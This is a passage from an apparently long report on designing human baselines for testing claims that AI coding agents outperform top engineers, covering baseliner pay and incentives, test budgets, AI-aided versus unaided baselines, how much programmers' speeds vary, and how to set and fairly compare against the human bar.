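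### What baseliners have been paid

METR offered baseliners $100 an hour plus bonuses of "up to $150/hour", and said it might pay more for very skilled people. It calculates the bonuses from the average time baseliners take to finish a task, not from the hours each person works. For each hour of that average, everyone who completes the task gets $50 and the fastest person gets a further $100.

Suppose three people finish the same task in 4, 8 and 12 hours, so that the average is 8.

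| Time taken | Hourly pay | Completion bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | $400 | $800 | $1,600 | $400 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $400 | none | $1,200 | $150 |
| 12 hours | $1,200 | $400 | none | $1,600 | $133 |

The slowest person takes home as much as the fastest, but the winner earns a very good hourly rate and the others earn much less.

More recent offers are in the same range. Mercor's 2026 advertisement for baseliners lists $82.50, per task in one place and per hour in another. Only the hourly reading makes sense for open-ended research work. Mercor's *Sr. Software Engineer* advertisement, also from 2026, offers $70 to $150 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn priced their experts' time at $119 an hour.

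Pay figures for AI companies' own engineers are patchy, but METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, so they can serve as a rough guide. Rise, a job board, puts the salary for a senior research post at METR between $258,000 and $451,000 a year, though this may be the board's own estimate. The average is about $354,000, or $177 an hour over 2,000 working hours. Senior staff at AI companies usually also receive shares, which can be worth more than the salary. METR's basic $100 an hour is therefore well below what these engineers already earn, and they would have to give up evenings and weekends to do the work.

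Esposito and Zhang provide some evidence of how far above their usual pay experts need to be offered. They use data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a talent platform. These people earned about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and 35 to 50% more for the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials. Adding that higher premium to $177 gives about $240 to $265 an hour, before any allowance for shares.

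This evidence is limited because the workers reported their own main salaries, and micro1 benefits from the belief that experts are scarce and worth paying for. The data also show only that scarcer experts earn more. They don't track prices as models improve, though Esposito and Zhang treat the premiums as support for their assumption that the cost of good test questions rises ever more steeply as AI improves.

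### How pay affects the work

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with help from AI, distinguishes base pay from bonuses that reward completion, reward performance or depend partly on luck. Of 97 papers, 52 mentioned a bonus. Most such studies involve much less work than a week of engineering (one paid each participant a flat $2.50), but the same categories apply.

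Hourly pay protects baseliners because they still get paid if the instructions are unclear or the test environment breaks, so people with other options are more likely to take part. It also lets them take time to check their work. But it suits a test of speed poorly, because someone who finishes in 20 hours earns half as much as someone who takes 40.

A completion bonus can discourage persistence when baseliners are free to move on to other tasks. An engineer on METR's terms might be stuck on a task that takes eight hours on average, and think that ten more hours would give them a 10% chance of solving it and earning the $400 completion bonus. Their expected bonus for those hours is $40, or $4 an hour. On a new eight-hour task that they have a 70% chance of solving, it is $280, or $35 an hour. They get the basic $100 either way, so it makes sense to quit. Kwa and colleagues blamed many of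 METR's failed attempts on this kind of calculation. A tester could prevent it by giving each engineer one task at a time, with no new task until the hours booked for the current one have passed.

Speed bonuses make sense when measuring how long a task takes, and METR asks its baseliners to work as quickly as possible. But a bonus for the fastest person only motivates people who think they might win, so someone who suspects that a specialist is attempting the same task may ignore it. The bonus also discourages care, because every extra check takes time. If the automatic grader has gaps, the bonus may go to whoever wrote the roughest code that passed. On open-ended tasks, METR gives its larger bonus to the person with the highest score, regardless of speed.

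A flat fee, paid only for a correct solution, would give engineers the strongest incentive to finish quickly. But they would bear all the risk, and the best ones could easily find safer work. One compromise is to book an engineer for 40 hours at $250 an hour and pay the full $10,000 for a correct solution, however early it arrives. An engineer who finishes in 25 hours would then have the other 15 free. One who gives up would be paid only for the hours worked, which comes to $6,250 after 25 hours. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote the code could award a separate bonus for quality.

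Weak incentives for human baseliners can change how a model appears to compare with them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR has played down its baseliners' success rates because they had little reason to persist with long tasks. The post nevertheless proposes using those rates to find the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the humans. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports the result of this method for Claude Opus 4.5, an absurd horizon of more than 800,000 years. The estimate falls to 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks.

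The method exaggerates the effect, because two nearly identical success curves can cross almost anywhere. But the correction is plausible, and with it Claude goes from beating the humans at any task length to losing to them on tasks longer than about half an hour. Finding out how much better METR's baseliners would have done with other incentives would require paying a similar group under those incentives.

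### A budget for 30 tasks

Suppose a tester has 30 tasks, wants five successful attempts at each, and expects each attempt to take 40 hours. If every attempt succeeds, the work takes 6,000 hours. If half the attempts fail, as on METR's longer suites, and failures also take the full 40 hours, the tester must pay for 300 attempts, or 12,000 hours. That is nearly five times the human working time behind METR's original time horizons.

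| Hourly pay | If every attempt succeeds | If half fail |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| $250 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $1,000 | $6 million | $12 million |

The lowest rate is METR's basic pay, the middle one is roughly what micro1's premiums suggest for a senior engineer, and the highest matches a package worth $2 million a year. METR's bonuses would raise the $1.2 million to about $1.6 million. Jaffe and Sherburn spent $9,123 on each expert attempt, including computing, and 300 attempts at that cost would come to $2.7 million.

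The parts of the calculation are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the total by the same proportion. The hourly rate varies most, by a factor of ten between the top and bottom rows. A high failure rate can matter nearly as much. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the 12,000 hours become 24,000. If people who are going to fail give up after ten hours, the original total falls to 7,500. Open-ended tasks avoid the problem of failed attempts, because every serious attempt produces a usable score.

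The tester could change the target of five successes per task. Lowering it to two would cut the bill by 60%, but the tester would then be unable to tell whether a gap between two engineers came from skill or luck.

The table leaves out several costs. If the tester needs 100 engineers and one applicant in four is good enough, screening applicants with an eight-hour paid work sample adds 3,200 hours. Sixteen hours of paid study before each attempt, the most that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed, would add another 4,800 hours. The tester also needs people to recruit baseliners, answer their questions and check their recordings. METR has advertised for a Human Data Lead and for an engineer to work on its human data pipeline.

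Longer tasks will probably do the most to raise the total cost over time. According to METR's January post, AI time horizons have doubled every six or seven months over the long run. To keep up, testers would have to double the length of their tasks at the same pace. In a little over a year, 40-hour tasks would become 160-hour tasks, and the $3 million test would cost $12 million at the same hourly pay. Each attempt would then take a month of full-time work, which would rule out nearly everyone with a job.

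An AI company could afford any of these sums, but an independent tester might struggle, and taking the company's money would bring back the conflict of interest. Esposito and Zhang expect private organisations to underinvest in good tests because most of the benefit goes to others, and they argue for public funding.

A tester with a fixed $3 million could pay $250 an hour for all 30 tasks, or $1,000 an hour for seven of them. Seven tasks would provide little evidence about the breadth of coding that the superhuman coder definition requires. The tester would do better to start with the cheaper engineers on every task and bring in the expensive ones only where the agent has won. A stronger engineer can't change the verdict on a task the agent has already lost. The tester would have to announce this plan in advance, because it gives only the humans a second chance.

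## Should the human engineer work with or without AI help?

A tester must decide whether top engineers will work with AI tools, which gives an aided baseline, or without them, which gives an unaided one. METR's time horizon suite contains both kinds, because METR banned AI on many of the tasks but allowed it on RE-Bench. The mixture matters because people finish sooner with AI, which makes the same model appear to have a shorter horizon, as *WeirdML time horizons* notes.

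### Why engineers refuse to work without AI

While studying how AI affects productivity, METR learned how hard it is to collect work done without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports its first trial, in which 16 developers took 19% longer to complete tasks in their own projects when they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

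*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. The developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

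With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

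The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, although it thinks developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more. Because pay fell while AI improved, the experiment can't show how many people would have stayed for the original rate.

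METR found smaller problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long either task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when AI was banned, and one finished none of those tasks. Others told METR that the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, so a shorter time didn't always mean they had done the same work faster.

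Nobody knows how big the gap is now between aided and unaided engineers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions chosen to favour large effects, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

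A ban on AI would cause fewer problems for a tester collecting baselines than it did for METR. METR's developers were working on their own projects, so the ban delayed work they cared about. For an engineer doing a tester's task, the ban only makes the work less comfortable, and higher pay can make up for that. The tester also chooses the tasks, so engineers can't withhold the tedious ones. METR is considering fixed tasks for its own research, and shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay.

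### Have engineers become slower without AI?

Even engineers who agree to work without AI may have become worse at it. Some advocates of testing people together with AI claim that a METR task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes them 20, but they give no measurement to support this.

If they were right, new unaided baselines would overstate AI ability. Tasks would count as 2.5 times as long as before, so an agent with a four-hour horizon by 2024 standards would appear to have a ten-hour one. The distortion would be worse if a tester kept the old times for short tasks and timed only the new, longer ones, because agents would seem to improve suddenly when they reached the long tasks.

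Engineers seem to be getting less practice at writing code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Their work had shifted towards directing and checking AI.

The experiments that people usually cite show that people can fail to learn something when AI does it for them. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, people who had used AI on unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later test of skill. In the other, people with unrestricted AI failed 77% of later maintenance tasks without it, compared with 39% for people whose AI use had been more structured. These results are less relevant to an engineer who had ten years' experience before coding agents existed.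 That engineer has already learned the skills, and the question is how much they have forgotten.

There is some evidence from medicine that doctors lose skill after working with AI. After AI became routine in colonoscopies, the share of procedures without AI in which experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that this finding is disputed because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the detection rate fell by about a fifth, far less than would turn 8 hours into 20.

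Other evidence, however, suggests that working with AI can improve people's later performance without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used it. In another experiment, senior patent lawyers who had spent three months with AI outperformed a control group on a task without it, though junior lawyers showed no average gain.

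Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, and infers AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly. Yao found no clear link among people who had also reached elite contests that ban AI. One explanation is that these contests select people who use AI to help them practise rather than to solve the problems for them. The data can't prove this, since good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, but the results suggest that heavy AI use need not ruin a top programmer's unaided skill.

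The 20-hour claim therefore looks too high for experienced engineers, though they may well be out of practice. A tester could check by asking engineers with backgrounds similar to those of METR's original baseliners to repeat some of its eight-hour tasks. Twenty attempts would cost $40,000 at $100 an hour, even if each took 20 hours. Giving half of the engineers a week of paid practice first would show whether practice restores their old speed.

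The tester would also have to define "without AI". METR's 2025 trial banned chatbots and AI autocompletion but allowed search engines. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, and that answer may be all an engineer needs for a small coding problem.

### Four possible opponents

Aided baselines differ in which AI the engineer gets, and this changes what a win over them would show.

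| Opponent | What it would show if the AI won | What happens to the bar over time |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided engineer | The AI does the task better than a person alone | Stays put, unless engineers' unaided skills decline |
| Engineer with an older model | The AI alone has overtaken people working with last year's tools | Stays put until the tester picks a newer model |
| Engineer with the model under test | The engineer adds nothing, or makes things worse | Rises with every new model |
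| Engineer directing a fixed coding agent | The AI can replace an engineer who manages that agent | Stays put while the agent remains available |

An engineer working without AI is the right baseline for the automated coder milestone, since the AI Futures Project's footnote compares AI with a company's human coders working without AI. But outperforming that engineer doesn't show that a company could do without its staff, who all have access to AI.

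Engineers are easier to recruit if they can use an older AI model than if they must work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how such a test might work. METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

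This pilot used a single task. Because both groups included people, it measured what the newer model adds to a person's work. If Fable 5 were run alone on the same script, the Opus group could serve as a baseline. A tester could also chain comparisons across several generations of models. If the next model gave people a further speed-up of 1.5, it would be 2.7 times as useful as Opus 4.6 on that task. But errors would multiply along with the speed-ups, so a long chain would become unreliable.

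A fixed coding agent, such as the one in TasteVal, gives every engineer the same help. If the AI under test must also work through that agent, a win shows that it is better at deciding what to do, whereas an AI that can write its own code might win through better coding instead. The fixed agent will also become outdated, and engineers may be nearly as reluctant to work with a two-year-old tool as with none.

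Allowing AI help can make a human baseline much harder to beat. In *CentaurEval*, a benchmark for human–AI teams, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 people two coding tasks to do alone and two to do with an AI assistant, with an hour for each. They passed 18.9% of the tasks alone and 31.1% with AI. An AI that passed 25% would have beaten these people when they worked alone but lost to them when they had AI help. The gap was widest on the hardest third of the tasks, where they succeeded in two of 30 attempts alone and seven of 30 with AI.

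Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, passed 0.67%. That figure is a poor measure of its general ability, because Luo and colleagues accepted only types of task that leading models almost always failed. They also warn that better models may solve these tasks without people, and the models they tested date from mid-2025. Their participants were students and recent graduates, so top engineers might gain more or less from AI.

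### Does the human still add anything?

Some advocates of human–AI testing, which they call "cyborg evals", propose comparing a model alone with a person using the same model. If the model alone does as well as the pair, the person is no longer contributing. That result seems more relevant to full automation than the model beating someone who works without AI.

The advocates support the idea with the history of chess. In their account, computers and the best humans were nearly equal in 1997, and computers were ahead by 2005. Teams of people and computers beat computers alone from 2005 to 2007. It is disputed whether teams still had an advantage from 2010 to 2017, and they had none after that.

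The evidence supports the beginning of this account. The computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½ in 1997, humans and computers drew three matches in 2002 and 2003, and computers won decisively in 2005 and 2006.

The teams' advantage is less certain. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a strong program from 2013 to judge games from 2005 to 2008. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often their moves matched that program's. Their average error was slightly worse than that of computers playing alone. These are indirect measures, and teams may have been better at some parts of the game than others.

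The end date is plausible. In a 2017 tournament open to both programs and human-computer teams, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third. One tournament isn't conclusive, and Kasparov still believed that year that a team with the right person could beat the best computers. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person in these teams had mainly chosen between programs when they disagreed, and a program now does that too. Engineers who spend their days choosing between the outputs of several agents might be replaced in the same way.

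If the 2017 result marks the end of the teams' advantage, that advantage lasted about 12 years after computers had clearly overtaken the best players. Throughout that period, computers would have failed a test of superhuman chess against aided humans, even though no unaided person could expect to win a match against one. That is a strong reason not to define "superhuman" by the aided test, though it is still a good test of whether people are worth keeping in the process.

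Chess also suggests that the best person without AI may not be the best with it. Amateurs skilled at using chess software won the first of the big team tournaments, ahead of grandmasters. A tester who chose engineers for their unaided skill might therefore set the bar for AI-aided performance too low.

Comparing a model with a pair can mislead in other ways. On an easy task both may get full marks, so the person seems to add nothing. The person may also use the AI badly, as the developers in METR's first trial perhaps did, and the model can then win without being very good. Open-ended tasks and practice with the tools would reduce these problems. The tester should also cap the pair's spending on AI, so that the engineer can't win just by paying for more runs.

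### A stable bar or a realistic one

The best argument for unaided baselines is that they keep results comparable. If a model improves and the engineers it is compared with also use the improved model, the gap between them may not change, and a reader could miss the progress. A fixed set of unaided results would make the improvement clear.

Supporters of aided baselines can reply that hardly any top engineer works without AI now. Beating a company's best engineer after taking away their usual tools is a bit like beating an accountant who isn't allowed a spreadsheet. A government that wants to know whether people still matter to AI research also learns more from testing them with the tools they normally use.

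The unaided bar seems the better choice for testing the claim that an AI codes better than people, because an aided bar partly measures the AI's own ability. An aided test can then show whether people still improve on what the AI does alone. The same engineers could take both tests, doing some tasks with AI and others without, as Luo and colleagues' participants did. If AI halved the time per attempt, adding an aided attempt for every unaided one would raise the cost of the $3 million test to about $4.5 million, not including the cost of running the AI.

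Unaided results are more urgent to collect because engineers who are willing and able to work for days without AI will probably become scarcer. Testers can get aided results at any time. If the tasks stay secret, unaided times recorded now could still serve as the baseline for a model released in 2028.

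## How much do expert programmers differ, and whose result should set the bar?

When ten good engineers do the same task, the slowest may take several times as long as the fastest. A tester has to turn their times into a single bar for the AI to beat. Using the fastest engineer's time instead of a typical engineer's can easily double the speed the AI must reach.

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, but that gap reflects the maintainers' familiarity with the code as well as their skill. Studies that give everyone the same unfamiliar task are better evidence of how much skill varies.

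### The 28:1 ratio

The most famous figure for how much programmers differ comes from a study of debugging, Sackman, Erikson and Grant's *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968). In the 1960s, programmers were beginning to work at terminals connected to a shared computer (online) instead of handing in their programs and waiting for the results (offline), and the study tested whether this made debugging faster. Twelve professionals with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one that evaluated algebraic equations and one that found the only path through a maze. They debugged one online and the other offline. Debugging time ran from the first version that compiled without serious errors until the program handled a standard set of inputs correctly.

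On the algebra program, the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28:1. On the maze program, the times ranged from 1 hour to 26. The 28:1 ratio became famous even though Sackman and colleagues warned that their samples were small and that nobody knew how representative the tasks were. Lampson (1967) had already criticised an earlier report of the experiment for not discussing what its numbers meant.

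Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the original data. The 28:1 ratio mixes online programmers with offline ones, who had to wait two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14:1. Three of the twelve programmers had written in assembly language instead of the recommended language, and leaving them out reduces the ratio to 9.5:1.

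Prechelt also objects to comparing the slowest person with the fastest, because the ratio grows with the size of the group. He prefers to split the group into a slower and a faster half and compare the middle person in each. This method gives a ratio of 3.3:1 for debugging the algebra program.

Prechelt then gathered working times for 614 people on 61 tasks from other experiments. The median person in the slower half typically took about twice as long as the median person in the faster half. Between the slowest and fastest quarters, the ratio was typically 2 or 3. People's times varied more for writing programs than for maintaining or understanding them. Most of the people were computer science students, and Prechelt thinks differences in practice could be larger because working programmers have more varied backgrounds.

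Others think the differences are larger. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls a tenfold difference between equally experienced programmers "one of the most replicated results in software engineering research". Much of this disagreement is about which two people to compare. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports that a group of Java programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours to do the same task, a ratio of 17:1, but the 75th percentile was only 2.55 times the 25th.

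The same page gives a ratio of 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But its percentiles appear to be of hours worked, which would make the 90th percentile a slow programmer. The 3.7 would then measure the gap between slow programmers and the median, not the gap between fast programmers and the median that an elite baseline depends on.

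### Professionals doing the same work

In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen analysed four datasets, mostly on professional developers, covering 21 tasks. The table's last column compares the speed of a developer faster than 90% of the group with that of one faster than only 10%.

| Developers | Tasks | Fast developer's speed relative to slow one's |
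|---|---|---|
| 20 from Norwegian companies | Five changes to a web system, averaging 4 to 12 hours | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| 494 on a US training course | Ten small programs in C, averaging 3 to 7 hours | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 100 from Eastern European offshoring companies | Five Java tasks, averaging 8 to 40 minutes | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| 16 from offshoring companies in Europe and Asia | One web project, averaging 41 hours | 3.8 |

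The average across all the tasks is about 4. The 16 developers on the web project had all received high ratings from previous clients and passed a trial task, yet they differed about as much as other programmers. Careful screening may therefore not make engineers perform alike on a week-long project, although this evidence comes from one project with few people. Prechelt found no sign that longer tasks produce larger differences, but most of his tasks were much shorter than a week.

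Jørgensen also cites a company where almost 200 programmers worked on the same application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%, about 17 times an equal share. Not all the programmers worked on it full time, which exaggerates the differences.

The 494 people in the table come from a course at the Software Engineering Institute in the US. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, uses the same people to argue that most of the differences come from a few very slow performances, with little evidence of "super programmers", while Jørgensen emphasises the long tail of very productive developers. Both describe the same pattern in different units. If a typical programmer needs 8 hours for a task, one who is four times slower needs 32 and one who is four times faster needs 2. The slow programmer is much further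 from typical in hours, but the fast one is much further in tasks per 8-hour day, completing four while the typical programmer completes one and the slow one completes a quarter of a task.

### How much is luck?

Some of the differences in these studies arise because the same person does better on some tasks than on others. Nichols ranked all 494 programmers on each of ten tasks and found that the gap between a programmer's best and worst ranks averaged 249 places. All but 12 beat the average time at least once. Even after ten tasks, he could conclude only that the top 5% belonged somewhere in the top 20%.

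Nichols attributes about half of the variation to differences between the same person's attempts. Jørgensen estimates 37% from the same data and 36% for the Norwegian developers. Their estimates probably differ because Jørgensen used the logarithms of people's speeds, which give extremely slow attempts less weight.

Both figures include some luck and some variation in how well a task suited the person doing it. The data can't separate the two because each person did each task only once. A database specialist who does unusually well on a database task may do so every time. For a tester who wants top engineers in the relevant speciality, that advantage is part of the skill to be measured, so luck accounts for less than half of the variation, perhaps less than a third.

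### Which result should be the bar?

Jørgensen found that developers' speeds are roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithms of their speeds form a bell curve. His variance estimates imply that this curve has a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.45 for the Norwegian developers and 0.59 for the people on the US course. With a σ of 0.59, someone one standard deviation above the median works 1.8 times as fast as the median.

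Suppose the median engineer takes 10 hours on a task and σ is 0.59. The bar could then be any of these:

| Bar | Time to beat |
|---|---|
| Mean time | 11.9 hours |
| Median time | 10 hours |
| 90th percentile of speed | 4.7 hours |
| Best of 10 engineers | about 4 hours |
| Best of 100 engineers | about 2.3 hours |
| Best possible | Unknown |

The mean is a poor choice for completion times because one person who gets badly stuck can raise it a lot. It also depends on whether the tester averages the times, which gives 11.9 hours, or averages people's speeds and converts back, which gives 8.4. The median is 10 hours either way, and so is METR's geometric mean if speeds are lognormal. Both describe a typical member of the group, so they suit an elite baseline only if everyone in the group is elite.

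The 90th percentile describes a very good engineer and, unlike the best result, doesn't tend to rise as more people take the test. But a tester needs a lot of people to measure it, because with only ten engineers it depends almost entirely on the top two. It also means little unless the tester says which population the group represents, since the 90th percentile of all professional programmers might be an ordinary engineer at an AI company.

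The best observed result is the most natural bar for a claim about "the best engineer" and is easy to explain, but it is the most sensitive to luck and to how many people the tester could afford.

No one knows the best possible result on most tasks. Even where there is a limit, such as how fast a program could run on a given chip, an AI could fall well short of it and still beat every human, just as chess programs became superhuman without playing perfectly.

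An elite baseline should probably be the median result of a group chosen as elite before the test begins. For a claim about one company's best engineer, the baseline should be that engineer's typical result over many tasks. Both set a high bar because of who took the test, without relying on a single exceptional result.

### Why the best result rises with the number tested

If speeds are lognormal, the best of *n* people typically works at this multiple of the median speed:

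e^(σ × *m*)

Here *m* is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two people, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table gives the result for Jørgensen's two values of σ and for 0.7. A σ of 0.7 would suit a more varied group or harder work, though only one of his 21 tasks produced differences that large.

| People tested | σ = 0.45 | σ = 0.59 | σ = 0.7 |
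|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 9.7 |

With a σ of 0.7, a tester who hires 100 people instead of two therefore gets a bar almost four times as high, even if both groups come from the same population. A developer that wants its AI to win can hire fewer people. With the same σ, an agent that works 100 times as fast as the median engineer would be about 34 times as fast as the best of ten engineers, but only 17 times as fast as the best of 100. The test for a superhuman coder requires 30 times the best engineer's speed, so the agent would pass if the tester hired ten engineers and fail if the tester hired 100.

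The bottom row is the least reliable. For about half of the tasks, Jørgensen found that a distribution with fewer extremely fast people fitted better than the lognormal. The two distributions are hard to tell apart in a sample of 20, but they give different predictions for the best of 1,000.

### How many engineers to recruit

If a tester recruits *n* people at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 10% is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which reaches 95% with 29 recruits. For the top 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99^*n*, and reaching 95% takes 299 recruits. At $250 an hour, paying all 299 to do one 40-hour task would cost $2.99 million, about what the earlier budget allowed for all 30 tasks.

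A tester would look for elite engineers through nominations and work samples. If half the candidates in the resulting pool were in the top 1%, five recruits would give a 97% chance of including at least one top-1% engineer. If only a fifth were, 14 recruits would give a 96% chance. Targeted recruitment also lets the tester use the group's median as the bar instead of relying on one outstanding member.

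But the tester has to know how good the pool is. Even with ten tasks, Nichols could place his best performers only within the top 20%, and most recruiters use far fewer. Written tests may not help, because Sackman and colleagues found that scores on a test of programming knowledge correlated with trainees' class grades but had no detectable relationship with experienced programmers' performance. A tester can be much more confident in claiming to have recruited people whom their colleagues considered exceptional than in claiming to have tested the top 1%.

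### The winner's luck

The fastest person on a task is usually both skilled and lucky. If half the variance in log speed comes from luck, the winner's expected true lead over the average person is half the observed lead.

This holds on the logarithmic scale, so a winner who finishes four times as fast as the median engineer has an expected true lead of a factor of two, the square root of four. Jørgensen's estimate would allow luck to account for at most 37% of the variance, and at 37% the expected true lead is a factor of 2.4.

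The winner may not be the most skilled engineer in the group. Suppose ten people attempt one task, σ is 0.59 and 37% of the variance is luck. The winner will typically appear to be 2.5 times as fast as the median, but their true speed will be about 1.8 times the median. The most skilled engineer will typically have a true speed about 2.1 times the median, but may have finished third because of bad luck.

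A tester who uses the winner's time as "the best engineer's speed" therefore sets the bar too high for the AI. Testing too few people sets it too low, but the two errors generally won't cancel out.

The remedy is to test the top scorers again on new tasks and use only the new results. A tester could give ten engineers three short qualifying tasks, then have the best two do the tasks used for the baseline. Their luck on the qualifying tasks won't carry over, so their average on the new tasks is a fair estimate of how well they perform. The new tasks should be in the same speciality, so that real talent for that kind of work still counts. To measure how far ahead of their colleagues these two are, the tester must also give the new tasks to some of the other engineers.

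### What happened to the failed attempts?

Leaving out unsuccessful attempts makes people look faster than they are. Suppose two engineers finish a task in 6 and 9 hours, while three others give up after 10, 12 and 12. METR's method counts only the successes, so it estimates the task's length at about 7.3 hours. But three of the five would have needed more than 10 hours, so the median time to finish is more than 10 hours.

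The engineers who succeed can also look more alike than the full group. On the hardest of the short Java tasks in Jørgensen's data, only 15 of 100 developers produced an acceptable solution. Among those 15, a fast developer was 1.26 times as fast as a slow one, compared with about 2.7 times on the other four tasks. A tester who saw only those 15 completion times might conclude that programmers hardly differ, because the times leave out the 85 developers who failed.

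Ignoring failures can also lead a tester to pick the wrong person as the best engineer. For example, one engineer might solve three of ten tasks in 4 hours each and abandon the other seven after 6 hours each, while another solves all ten in 8 hours each. The first engineer is twice as fast on successful attempts, but spends 18 hours per solved task when failed attempts are included, compared with 8 hours for the second.

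A tester can avoid much of this bias by giving everyone the same time limit and treating a failure as a time longer than the limit. The median is then still known as long as more than half succeed. Testers can also return faulty work for correction until it is acceptable, as the researchers did for three of Jørgensen's four data sets, but they must then give the agent the same feedback and chance to correct its work.

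Kwa and colleagues treat human and agent failures differently when calculating METR's time horizons. They do count an agent's failures, which lower its success rate and so shorten its horizon. Anyone testing a claim that an AI beats people should publish both success rates and, where possible, count failures the same way for both.

### Matching attempts and reporting uncertainty

An agent can attempt the same task many times without remembering earlier attempts, which no engineer can do. This makes it easy to give the agent an unfair advantage. Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of its runs, while an engineer has a 60% chance of solving it. If the agent gets ten runs and any success counts, its chance rises to 89%, and it appears to beat the engineer. But if ten such engineers tried the task, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

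Allowing an agent multiple runs is fair if the agent chooses which one to submit, since an engineer may also try several approaches before submitting one. The agent must choose using only the information an engineer would have, and all its runs must count towards its time and cost. The agent gains an unfair advantage if the tester grades every run with a hidden test and reports the best.

Evaluators should decide before the test how many attempts each side gets, and should summarise both sides' results in the same way. If the bar is the best of five engineers, the agent gets five runs and its best one counts. Jaffe and Sherburn use a best-of-two rule in TasteVal. If the bar is one engineer's average over many tasks, the agent's score is its average over runs of those tasks. Both sides should have the same grader and the same chances to see their scores.

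Comparing averages is usually better than comparing best results. A best-of-five comparison isn't entirely fair even when both sides get five attempts, because runs of the same agent differ only in luck, while engineers also differ in skill.

The tester should then report how much the result might change with different engineers, tasks or runs of the agent. A common method is to redraw the data at random thousands of times, repeating some results and leaving others out, and recalculate the answer each time. Kwa and colleagues do this for tasks and runs. Redrawing the engineers too is simple in principle, but the method works badly for a best observed result, because no redrawn group can include anyone better than the best engineer in the original group. A median or an average is less affected by this problem.

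Human samples are often too small for precise conclusions. Prechelt estimated that software experiments with groups of at least 12 people had, on average, less than a 40% chance of detecting a real difference in working time. Adding tasks doesn't necessarily help. If five elite engineers each did all 30 tasks, and their skill varied as much as it did among Nichols's programmers, the average would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, because every task depends on the same five people. With five different engineers for every task, or 150 in all, the uncertainty would fall to about 10%.

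If an agent appeared to be 40 times as fast as the group of five, the uncertainty about people alone would give a range of about 26 to 61 times. The tester could not yet claim that the agent was at least 30 times as fast. The choice of tasks and the variation between runs would widen the range further.

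## What have contests and hiring tests against the best programmers shown?

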